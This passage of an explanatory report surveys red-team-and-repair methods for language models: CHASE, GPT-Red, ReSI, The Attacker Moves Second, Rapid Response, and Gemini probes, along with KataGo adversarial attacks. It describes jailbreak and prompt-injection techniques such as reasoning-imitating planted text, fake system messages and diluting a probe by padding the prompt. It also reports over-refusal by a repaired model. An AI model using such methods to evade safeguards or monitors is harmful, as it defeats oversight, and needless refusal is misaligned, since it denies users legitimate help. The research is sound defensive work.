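CHASE is a better test of whether such progress extends beyond the attacker that produced it. Markasserithodi and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and gave their attacker no examples of known jailbreaks. They tested each repaired model on five attacks not used in training. These included PAIR, which rewrites a prompt based on the model's refusal, and AutoDAN, which mutates prompts and keeps the best ones. The table gives average harmfulness scores over two sets of 100 harmful requests,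 on a scale from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer).

| Held-out attack | Before | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.060 |
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.508 | 0.346 | 0.248 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.088 |

The first iteration reduced the average harm score by 43%, the second by 40% and the third by 29%, each relative to the score before that iteration. If the absolute drops kept shrinking at the latest rate, the score would settle near 0.08. Three iterations are too few to make that estimate reliable, but they provide no evidence that the score would approach zero.

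The attacks succeeded more often over time, but the answers they produced got worse. The success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and then to 0.76, although the defender was supposed to be getting harder to attack. A developer who looked only at this rate would have thought the defender was getting easier to attack, because the rate counts an attack as successful even if the answer is of little use. On a five-point scale, the answers' average convincingness fell from 4.79 to 2.83 and then to 2.38. The harmfulness score of the attacker's results fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then to 0.22.

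These averages combine two sets of requests. On one set, the harmfulness of what the attacker obtained kept falling, to 0.13. On the other, it was 0.31 in both the second and third iterations, so the newest attacker did about as well there as the previous one.

The repair also made the model less useful. On MT-Bench, which rates answers in conversation out of 10, its score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics, science and the humanities. It answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and only 8% of those about games or fiction. It refused none of 100 harmless prompts from the Alpaca collection, but the researchers had taken its harmless training examples from the same collection. All of these figures come from the first iteration, so the model that scored 0.115 after the third may have lost more ability than the drop in MT-Bench indicates.

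The model also became slightly worse at resisting translation attacks on one of the two sets. Its refusal rate fell from 92% before the repair to 77% afterwards, and the harmfulness score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The score remained low, but it was higher than before the repair in all three iterations. The researchers suspect that training in English had weakened the model's safety training in other languages.

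### Narrow and broad attack data

The gains on held-out attacks could have come from the variety of the CHASE attacker's prompts, or from the training method regardless of the attacks used. To find out, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the first iteration with the same model and settings but replaced their attacker's prompts with prompts from PAIR.

The model trained on PAIR attacks resisted PAIR much better than the model trained on CHASE attacks. Its harmfulness score fell by 87% on one set of requests and 72% on the other, compared with 28% and 20% for the CHASE-trained model. But on the other four attacks, training on PAIR reduced the average score by about 9%, while training on CHASE attacks reduced it by about 51%. Testing only on PAIR would have favored the model that was weaker, on average, against the other four attacks.

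This is good evidence that the choice of attacks matters as well as the training method. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation that an attacker without templates discovers the basic elements shared by most jailbreaks. Their defender may instead have learned to distrust fictional framing in general, which would also help against the held-out attacks because many of them use it. The XSTest results fit this second explanation, and the researchers describe the extra refusals in fictional settings as a trade-off of the defence.

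Even the broadly trained model had trouble with live attacks. In a separate standard test, it withstood every stored PAIR attack the researchers tried, but when they ran PAIR afresh and let it adapt to the model's refusals, the average harmfulness score was still 0.508 after one iteration.

### More passes without more training

A defence can also make repeated attempts while answering a single request. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model to do this. When a safety classifier flags a request, the guard writes instructions for the main model about what to refuse and what it can safely answer. Another model scores the main model's answer. If the score is too low, the guard reads its failed instructions and writes new ones.

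Li and colleagues allowed 1, 2, 5 or 10 of these passes, which they call rounds. They kept the guard fixed during the test and used stored attacks, so the attacker could not respond to the defence. Their results show how quickly further rounds stop improving one defence, but not whether repeated repair defeats an attacker who also adapts.

Most of the improvement came in the first two passes. When PAIR was used to attack Qwen-7B, a small open model, 41.9% of requests succeeded with no defence, 8.1% after one pass, 2.8% after two, 2.2% after five and 3.4% after ten. With a different attack, 4.4% succeeded after one or two passes and 6.6% after five. That rise, from about 14 to 21 of 320 requests, could easily be chance. The gains generally levelled off after two to five passes, often with a few per cent of attacks still succeeding.

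The researchers also ran an attack that could revise its approach up to 20 times for each request. On Mistral-7B, another small open model, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 45.3% to 11.3% of requests and raised the average number of revisions from about 6 to about 15.

Retraining the guard helped in a way that extra passes could not. Li and colleagues expanded the guard's training data with examples of another attack, TAP, which searches through many rewordings. TAP's success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 10.3% to 3.1%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack they had not added, fell from 6.3% to 3.1%.

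### A loop that stops when repairs cost too much

ReSI checks for over-refusal and loss of ability before continuing to another round. In each round, three automated methods attack the current model, and a program uses the successful attacks to retrain it in several ways. To pass, a retrained candidate must be less vulnerable to attacks than the current model, and it must stay within three percentage points of the original model on both answering harmless prompts and following instructions. The best candidate that passes becomes the next round's target. If none passes, the loop stops and keeps the current model.

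Comparing each candidate's abilities with the original model's, rather than with the previous round's, is sensible because otherwise a model could lose three points in every round and still pass. But the standard configuration checks harmless prompts with only 50 examples, so a candidate passes if it loses one answer but fails if it loses two, and a single unlucky answer can stop the loop. The gate also doesn't test reasoning or knowledge. One of the four models, Ministral, passed it but lost about five points on a test of difficult science questions.

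Zheng and colleagues accepted one round of changes for one model, two rounds for two others and three for the last. They tested the finished models with X-Teaming, a held-out attack that plans a multi-turn conversation and adapts to the model's responses. The attack can try up to ten plans for each harmful request, and the request counts as broken if any of them succeeds.

| Model | Requests broken before ReSI | Requests broken after ReSI | Accepted rounds |
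|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 80.50% | 16.98% | 2 |
| Ministral | 100.00% | 27.67% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 98.74% | 37.74% | 3 |
| Safin | 64.78% | 43.40% | 1 |
| Average | 86.01% | 31.45% | |

This is a large improvement against attacks that the loop had not used. But Zheng and colleagues report results only from before the first round and after the last, so the whole fall in attack success could have come from the first round. More accepted rounds were also not associated with a lower final attack success rate, though the models had different starting points and training.

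Safin's loop stopped because no candidate in its second round passed the gate, even though X-Teaming still succeeded on 43.40% of requests. A looser gate or a better training method might have allowed the loop to continue.

In one round for Qwen, an attack called H-CoT succeeded on 16% of test requests after a small training trial on 1,022 examples. When the program expanded the training to 4,092 examples, the rate rose to 26%, and the model also failed the gate because it followed instructions less well. Further reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 4% and restored enough of the model's ability to follow instructions for it to pass. The 4% is not an independent measure of success because the program used H-CoT results to choose between candidates. The X-Teaming results are better evidence, although each result comes from a single run.

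Zheng and colleagues also tested MAGIC, an earlier method that trains an attacker and a defender together. Under X-Teaming, the Qwen model trained with MAGIC had the same attack success rate as the ReSI version, 16.98%. On DeepSeek, MAGIC only reduced the rate from 98.74% to 97.48%. How robust a defender becomes through this kind of training evidently depends a great deal on the model used as the defender.

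### Self-play at OpenAI

GPT-Red is by far the largest known example of this kind of training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, as an attacker, using roughly as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. It then used the attacker to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. All the results below come from OpenAI.

OpenAI first tested the attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of the scenarios from the public prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary published alongside the research paper.

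Part of this lead comes from GPT-Red being able to try drafts on the defender before submitting an attack. OpenAI gave the same scenarios to GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or attack classes that GPT-Red has not explored.

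The attacker did find at least one important new weakness. When planted text imitated the defender's own reasoning, the defender acted on it as if it had reached the conclusion itself. Other researchers independently discovered the same attack at about the same time, so outsiders could have used it. This kind of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that OpenAI tested. The drop reflects better resistance to a known kind of attack, since OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

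GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts at direct prompt injection, OpenAI's term for a message in which the user tries to override rules set by the company that deployed the model. The tasks in this test were new, but GPT-Red had also been used to train the model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 1,400 attempts.

According to OpenAI's summary, the model kept its general abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often. If that is right, GPT-5.6 avoided the large trade-off seen in CHASE, perhaps because its training rewarded the defender for finishing the original task.

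GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests in the research paper. When OpenAI let GPT-Red attack it in the competition scenarios, where someone other than the user plants the text, just under 4% of attempts succeeded, about 80 times the 0.05% rate for direct injection. OpenAI also saved the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks for testing and trained the model only on the weaker half. On these and other held-out sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. The sets are deliberately difficult, and errors in some of them make a perfect score impossible, but the failure rates are still far above 0.05%, with the same attacker and the same family of models.

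### When the attacker stops winning

A defending model may still be vulnerable after a trained attacking model stops succeeding against it. The attacker, like a human red team, tries only a small sample of the possible inputs, and it can stop succeeding for reasons that have little to do with the defender.

One possibility is that the developer trained the defender last, as OpenAI did when it finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still adjust its text after each failed attempt, but OpenAI did not report retraining it against GPT-5.6 and testing it again. This is like measuring the success rate in the invented table just after a repair, when it is always 5%. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers and reports that more self-play training has so far kept finding new threats that break existing models.

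The attacker may also have stopped learning. Reinforcement learning works by comparing better and worse attempts, so an attacker facing a strong defender can stop improving if every attempt fails and scores zero, even if a successful attack exists. Markasserithodi and colleagues had the same problem with their defender. At first, it complied with nearly all of the successful attacks in its training data, so its answers scored zero and it had little to learn from. OpenAI reduces this risk for its attacker, GPT-Red, by often showing it how likely the defender was to produce each piece of its answer, which distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts.

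A third limit is that GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a limited set of unprivileged files in each attack. This keeps the attacks realistic, but it makes GPT-Red's failure weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who controls several web pages and an email account at once.

A developer can test some of these explanations. If the attacker still beats older defenders, it probably hasn't lost its skill. If it starts winning again after more training on the new defender, it failed earlier only because the defender had been trained more recently. A different attacker, trained separately and with different methods, gives a more independent check. This matters because, in the experiment with PAIR data, a defender nearly stopped one attack but its resistance to the others barely changed.

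Zheng and colleagues provide one outside result for the GPT-5.6 series, though it concerns jailbreaks and a different version of the model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Using X-Teaming, they succeeded on 56.69% of harmful requests, the lowest rate among the four leading models they tested, which included Claude Opus 5. The comparison with the ReSI models is slightly uncertain, because 56.69% is not a possible share of the 159 requests used for those models, so the researchers must have scored GPT-5.6-Luna on a different number. The result does not contradict OpenAI's figures for prompt injection, but it shows that a developer can report one failure in 2,000 against its own attacker while outsiders, using another kind of attack on a related model, succeed on more than half of their requests.

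## Whether a fix stops attacks it was not trained on

A model trained on a successful attack can learn to recognise its wording, its attack class or the harmful aim behind it. Any of these is enough to stop the original attack, so a developer who only replays old attacks can't tell which the model has learned. An attacker can reword a prompt in seconds and switch to another attack class with a little more effort, but must keep the same harmful aim.

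### Telling wording, class and aim apart

The invented company from the first section trained its model to refuse to write phishing emails when a user says they are props for a stage play. The table shows how the repaired model would be expected to respond to four tests, depending on what it learned from that training.

| Test after the repair | Learned the wording | Learned the attack class | Learned the aim |
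|---|---|---|---|
| The old stage plays, unchanged | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| New stage plays that ask for a phishing email | Succeed | Blocked | Blocked |
| A request for a phishing email in another language | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Harmless stage plays | Answered | Often refused | Answered |

If the test included no harmless plays, a model that had learned to refuse every request involving a play could appear to recognise fraud. The CHASE defender may be such a model, since it rarely answered harmless prompts about games or fiction.

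In practice, the company would see a success rate in each cell rather than a clear-cut result. A model can also learn the aim too narrowly. For example, it might recognise a request for a phishing email in any disguise but still write a fake invoice.

The hardest test is an adaptive attack, because the attacker looks for whatever the model failed to learn. The attack that succeeds shows how widely the fix applies. If it is another request framed as a stage play, the fix did not fully block even the kind of attack it was meant to stop.

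### One weakness in a Go program

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, in which two players place stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateur players can beat the attacker.

In the cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo does not detect the threat in time, whereas a human player would capture the small group inside the ring first. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

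Go programs are easier to study than language models because the rules decide who won, so there is no judge to make mistakes, and anyone can see whether an attack used a ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. Ideally, the repaired program would never lose a game that an ordinary human player could have saved.

#### Training on examples of the attack

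KataGo's developer had already begun a repair in December 2022. The program learns by playing against itself, and he started 0.08% of these games, later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions that contained the ring. The repaired program stopped losing to the original attacker.

Researchers then trained new attackers against successive versions of KataGo. The table gives the attackers' win rates when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before playing, and the December 2023 version needs only about 64 per move to play at a superhuman level.

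| KataGo version | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 97% |
| May 2023 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 75% |

All four attackers used the ring. After Tseng and colleagues reported the attacker from the December 2023 test, KataGo's developer added positions from its games to the training data. That attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 version. The next attacker made a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games. A developer who tested only the known attack would have concluded that the fix had worked.

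The rise from 47% to 75% does not show that the later repairs made KataGo weaker, because the researchers trained the attackers for different lengths of time and the versions did not all have the same design. None of the later attackers matched the original 97%, which suggests the repairs made successful attacks harder to find. But the last attacker needed little new training. The researchers started from an existing attacker and trained it further using 293 days of computing on one graphics processor. That was less than 1% of the computing used to train the May 2024 version of KataGo, or 9% including the existing attacker's earlier training.

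#### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also ran their own break-fix cycle, starting from the unrepaired KataGo. In each round, they trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

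After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The ninth-round attacker, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine attackers used the ring, though they varied its size, its position and the shape of the group inside it.

The researchers then trained two more attackers without access to the defenders from earlier rounds. The attackers won 81% and 91% of games when the defender used 512 search visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. So the repairs had made the program harder for an attacker starting afresh to beat, if the program had enough time to search.

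The new attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly, probably because they had got stuck during training. The attacker from round 9 could beat every defender in the series, including those from rounds 5, 6 and 8. A developer might reasonably have stopped after one of those earlier rounds and wrongly declared the weakness fixed.

The repairs also reduced the program's general strength. With equal search, the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games.

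#### A different kind of network

The weakness might have come from KataGo's type of neural network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program reached the level of top human players when it searched enough.

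The new program had the same weakness. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it with no further training. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78%, even though the program used 65,536 visits. This rules out the older type of network as the sole cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn what makes a ring vulnerable.

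#### How far the Go result reaches

Most of the new attacks belonged to a class that the developers knew about and had trained against for months. This is somewhat less surprising because the researchers made most of the new attackers by retraining ones that already used the ring, and retraining is unlikely to move an attacker away from the ring while some version of it still works. The experiments are therefore good evidence that repeated fixes had not stopped a known class of attack, but weak evidence about how many other classes exist.

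Two of the attackers started from an earlier program that had not yet learned to use the ring. One learned to use it anyway. The other found what the researchers call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more. After the developer added examples of the attack to the training data, it won none of 200 games.

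Tseng and colleagues see some hope because a defender needs little compute to learn to stop any fixed attack. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took about 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. If developers could produce varied attacks with much less compute, they might be able to train on enough of them to stop the whole class.

The researchers also gave their attackers an advantage that a chatbot's users lack. While planning its moves, an attacker could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to any position. And a language model may generalise better than a Go program, because it was trained on a great deal of text about fraud and weapons and doesn't have to learn what an attack looks like from game positions alone.

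### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models against attackers who adapt to the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against a fixed set of known attacks or used standard attack programs without adjusting them to the defence.

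Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defence. Their programs generated texts, scored the results and revised the most promising attempts. In some cases, the team also used reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the attacks. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

Three of the defences resemble the repair step of a break-fix cycle because they train the model on examples of attacks. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 100% of requests against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and in every case tested against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. MetaSecAlign, another defence against prompt injection, had let through 2% of attacks in a fixed test, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 96% of the time. Many of the successful attacks imitated instructions from the company that deployed the model.

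Seven other defences add protections around the model without changing it. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor try to detect attacks. MELON runs the task again with a different request in place of the user's and checks whether the model takes the same actions, which would suggest that planted text is directing it. The table gives the share of prompt-injection attacks that succeeded when each defence protected an agent doing office and travel tasks.

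| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. Anyone using it to test a new defence on that model would have measured a success rate of zero and could have credited a defence that did nothing.

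PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The remaining two defences also failed. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks, and the attacker beat it on 98% of requests. Data Sentinel checks for injections by telling a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted text. The attacker got past this check and made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

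These results show that a low success rate against known attacks is very weak evidence of resistance to new ones, but they don't show that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could win, not how much effort it would take. When they attacked the detectors, their program had access to each detector's confidence score, which an outsider often doesn't. They also consider detectors useful for stopping less sophisticated attackers. On Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of tries before the first success from 13 to 46, excluding scenarios in which the attacker never succeeded.

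The study also did not let developers repair their defences and have them tested again. Nasr and colleagues cite image classifiers as a precedent for better results. Training those classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection, but training that kept producing new attacks against the current model gave meaningful robustness, though only to the kinds of attack used in training. This supports using the loops described in the previous section rather than a single repair, but it does not suggest that such a loop would stop every class of attack.

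#### What people found that the program did not

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried injection attacks. The participants and the search program both attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of model, task and defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people attacked each scenario and the program had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. A developer who relies on one automated attacker, or on one tester, can therefore miss attacks that a large group would find.

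In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. At that rate, several attacks could still succeed when hundreds of people try. In another challenge, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), probably because different people took part or tried harder.

Human attackers had exposed the same problem before, as Li, Han and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. A defence that works well on single messages can still fail to detect an aim that a person reveals gradually over a conversation.

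### How far a few examples can reach

The best evidence that fixes carry over comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). It studies how well a developer can block a class of attacks after seeing only a few examples of it, rather than how to build a model that resists every attack.

The researchers used six jailbreak strategies, including gradual escalation, requests written in code, and harmful requests hidden inside a harmless writing or programming task. For each strategy, they took one successful attack and used a language model to generate as many as 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a safeguard classifier on the attacks, the imitations and ordinary user messages, and tested it on harmful requests that were not in the training data.

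The classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies as its training examples by 99.6%. The researchers also tested a variant of each strategy, such as one that used a different kind of code, to see whether the classifier had learned more than the surface features of each attack. It reduced the success rate of these variants by 93.6%. Both figures are averages over three main models.

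When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over both tests. With all the imitations, about 1.3% did. A developer can therefore stop more attacks by generating variations on a reported jailbreak before repairing the model.

Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns that matched the known attacks. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind to less than a fifteenth of what it had been, but they did much worse on the variants. The patterns mostly captured wording, unlike the trained classifier, which had learned something closer to the attack class.

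The results do not show whether the classifier learned to recognise an attack's harmful aim. Its training data included examples of all six strategies, so none of the tests used an entirely new one. Some of the variants were also less new than they seem. One added misspellings, translated words and random characters to an attack, but another strategy in the training data used the same tricks, so the classifier may have learned to recognise them from that strategy.

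The system refused harmless messages only slightly more often, but this test was favourable too, because the messages came from the same collection that the researchers had used to train the classifier. The researchers also note that an attacker who knows how the system responds might design attacks to get around it.

These findings are compatible with the results from Go and from *The Attacker Moves Second*. Peng and colleagues tested whether a repair stops the next attempts by people who reuse a known strategy or modify it slightly, while *The Attacker Moves Second* tested whether it stops someone who keeps searching until he finds a gap. A developer who faces many casual imitators of a published jailbreak has good reason to use rapid repair. It offers less protection when a single success could cause serious harm, because the developer can only respond after seeing the attack.

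### Two reports from Google DeepMind

Developers of large commercial models have reached a similar conclusion about their own fixes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind repeatedly attacked its Gemini models and trained them on the results. In the tests, the attacker plants text in content such as an email and tries to make Gemini send him the user's private data.

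An attacker in this position also has to generalise, because he writes his text without knowing what the user will ask or what the private data will look like. If *u* is the user's request, *d* is the private data and *x* is the planted text, he wants the *x* that maximises

E[*S*(*x*, *u*, *d*)],

where *S* is 1 if Gemini sends him the data and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over all the requests and data he might encounter. He can't calculate this average, so he improves his text on invented conversations and hopes that it also works on real ones. DeepMind's researchers do the same and then measure success on conversations that they did not use to write the attack. As with universal jailbreaks, they are most concerned about texts that work in many situations.

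Shi and colleagues found that training Gemini on attacks made it harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks, whereas some smaller experiments found large losses of ability. They also found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that did well on a fixed test. Shi and colleagues claim only that the model resists known attacks better, not that it is truly robust, because no one can list every possible attack. They recommend adding further defences around the model.

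Improving a model's general abilities did not reliably solve the problem either. Some models that were better at following instructions were easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

A fix can fail even without a new class of attack, simply because the prompt is longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small safeguard classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

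One cause is easy to see in a probe that gives each token a score and flags the prompt if the average is above zero. Suppose that 20 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is

(20 × 5 − 20 × 1) / 40 = 2,

so the probe flags it. If the attacker places the same 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000, the average is

(20 × 5 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99,

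and the probe lets it through. The request has the same aim and even the same wording, but the harmless text has diluted the signal.

Kramár and colleagues addressed this with probes that use the highest scores instead of an average over the whole prompt. In the example, the highest score is 5 in both prompts. The new probes handled long prompts better even though they were trained only on shorter ones. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The fix carried over to longer prompts because the researchers found out why the old probe failed and changed its design, rather than collecting more examples of the failure.

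The researchers kept long prompts, existing jailbreaks and automated attacks out of the training data to test the probes on them. They found that broad generalisation required varied training data as well as a better design, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained a problem. They also acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

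### When an attack class counts as new

The number of attack classes depends on how one sorts the attacks, so developers cannot reliably measure their progress by counting the classes they have learned to stop.

Nasr and colleagues read the attacks their search program had written and noticed no completely new strategy. The program had used codes, foreign languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, all of which people had described before. This suggests that attackers did not need a new class of attack, because versions of the old ones still worked. It is weaker evidence that the list of classes is nearly complete, because the program used a language model to generate attacks, and a model trained on existing text is likely to produce existing ideas.

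Requests written as verse show how hard it can be to tell whether an attack belongs to a new class. In 2025, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* presented verse as a distinct jailbreak method, but Meta's testers had already used requests for songs and poems against early versions of Llama 2. If verse is its own class, researchers were slow to recognise it, which suggests that red-teamers need to look for new ideas. But verse may instead belong with fiction and other creative writing, a class of attack that developers had known about for years and had not stopped. In that case, red-teamers would need to test old ideas more thoroughly.

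Lists of attacks also mix different kinds of categories. Among the six strategies in *Rapid Response*, gradual escalation is a way to conduct a conversation, ciphers are a way to write a request, and PAIR is a procedure for improving prompts. PAIR can produce many kinds of disguise. One of the researchers' imitations of a PAIR attack asks for help with a film script, which most people would call role-play or fiction.

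Attackers can also combine strategies. Six strategies form 15 pairs, so someone who counts each pair as a separate class has 21 classes, while someone who counts only the individual strategies has six. If a developer reports closing 90% of known classes, the model's actual robustness could therefore vary widely depending on how the classes were counted.

Developers could group two attacks together if training a model against either one also stops the other. This grouping can be tested, but the result can vary with the model and the training method. The effect can also be one-way, for example if training on varied attacks stops a narrow one but training on the narrow one does not stop the others.

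Training KataGo on the ring attack against its December 2023 version did not stop the ring attack against its May 2024 version, so by this sorting the two attacks belong to different classes. A human player would put them in the same class, because capturing the stones inside the ring defeats both.

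## How many weaknesses can remain after many rounds

After ten rounds of attack and repair, a developer knows how many weaknesses the red team has found but not how many it has missed. Software engineers have long had the same problem with bugs, and they estimate how many are left from how quickly new ones turn up. Two of their statistical models can fit the first few rounds equally well but make very different predictions for the next twenty.

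### A finite stock or a long tail

Goel and Okumoto's model treats bugs as a finite stock that testing uses up. According to GeeksforGeeks' *Goel-Okumoto Model*, a short tutorial, the model assumes that testers find bugs at a rate proportional to the number left, and that programmers remove each one immediately without adding new ones. If *a* is the number of bugs at the start, *b* the rate at which each one comes to light, and *m*(*t*) the expected number found by time *t*, then

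d*m*/d*t* = *b*(*a* − *m*), which gives *m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)).

The number of new bugs found shrinks by the same proportion each period. If testers find half the remaining bugs each week, less than one in a thousand is left after ten weeks.

Large programs usually improve more slowly than that. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, set out to explain a pattern that an earlier researcher had measured in IBM's mainframe operating systems. The chance that the *t*-th test fails was roughly *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, so IBM had to double its cumulative testing to halve the failure rate.

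One explanation for why overall improvement slows is that bugs differ widely in how easily testers find them. A single bug survives *t* random tests with probability e^(−*Et*), where *E* is the share of tests that trigger it, so its chance of surviving falls exponentially. But testers find the easy bugs first, and the remaining ones are harder and harder to find.

Suppose a chat assistant has ten weaknesses that each work on one attempt in 10, ten that each work on one in 100, and so on down to one in a million. The developer repairs each weakness the first time it works. After 100 attempts, the next attempt has a 4.7% chance of success. That chance falls to 0.47% after 1,000 attempts and 0.047% after 10,000. If the assistant had started with only the ten weaknesses that work on one attempt in 100, the chance would be 3.7% after 100 attempts and less than one in 200,000 after 1,000.

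The difference matters most when an attacker can make as many attempts as the developer did. If there is a long tail of hard weaknesses, the attacker can expect between four and five successes whether the developer stopped after 100 attempts or 10,000. But if the weaknesses are finite in number and similar to one another, the expected number of successes soon falls almost to zero as the developer makes more attempts.

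### Two curves that start together

The table compares the two models for a hypothetical red team. In the finite-stock model, the assistant starts with 60 weaknesses and the team finds half of those remaining each round. In the long-tail model, the expected total number of weaknesses found after *r* rounds is 27.3 × ln(1 + 2*r*), so the rate of new finds falls approximately as 1/*r*.

| Round | New finds, finite stock | New finds, long tail | Total, finite stock | Total, long tail |
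|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 13.9 | 45 | 43.9 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 52.5 | 53.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 2.7 | 59.9 | 83.1 |
| 20 | Under 0.001 | 1.4 | 60.0 | 101.4 |

A developer who stopped after three rounds could not tell whether the finite-stock model or the long-tail model was right. The two models' totals at that point differ by less than one weakness. Their finds in the third round differ by less than two, and chance alone can easily shift a count of about eight by three. But under the finite-stock model only seven or eight weaknesses are left to find, while under the long-tail model the team would find another 48 over the next 17 rounds.

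In the model used by Brady and colleagues, the failure rate that a team measures depends on the program's initial quality, the number of tests and the range of inputs the team tries. It gives almost no information about inputs outside that range. Testing removes only as many bugs as necessary for the program to pass the tests, which the researchers call a version of Murphy's law. In their experience, a debugging team quickly reached diminishing returns, and the next tester often found important bugs soon afterwards. They therefore recommend that testers with different backgrounds work at the same time rather than in sequence.

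### The chance that the next success is new

A developer can estimate what the red team has missed without choosing between the two curves. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of attack classes that have appeared exactly once:

P(next success belongs to an unseen class) ≈ classes seen once / all successes.

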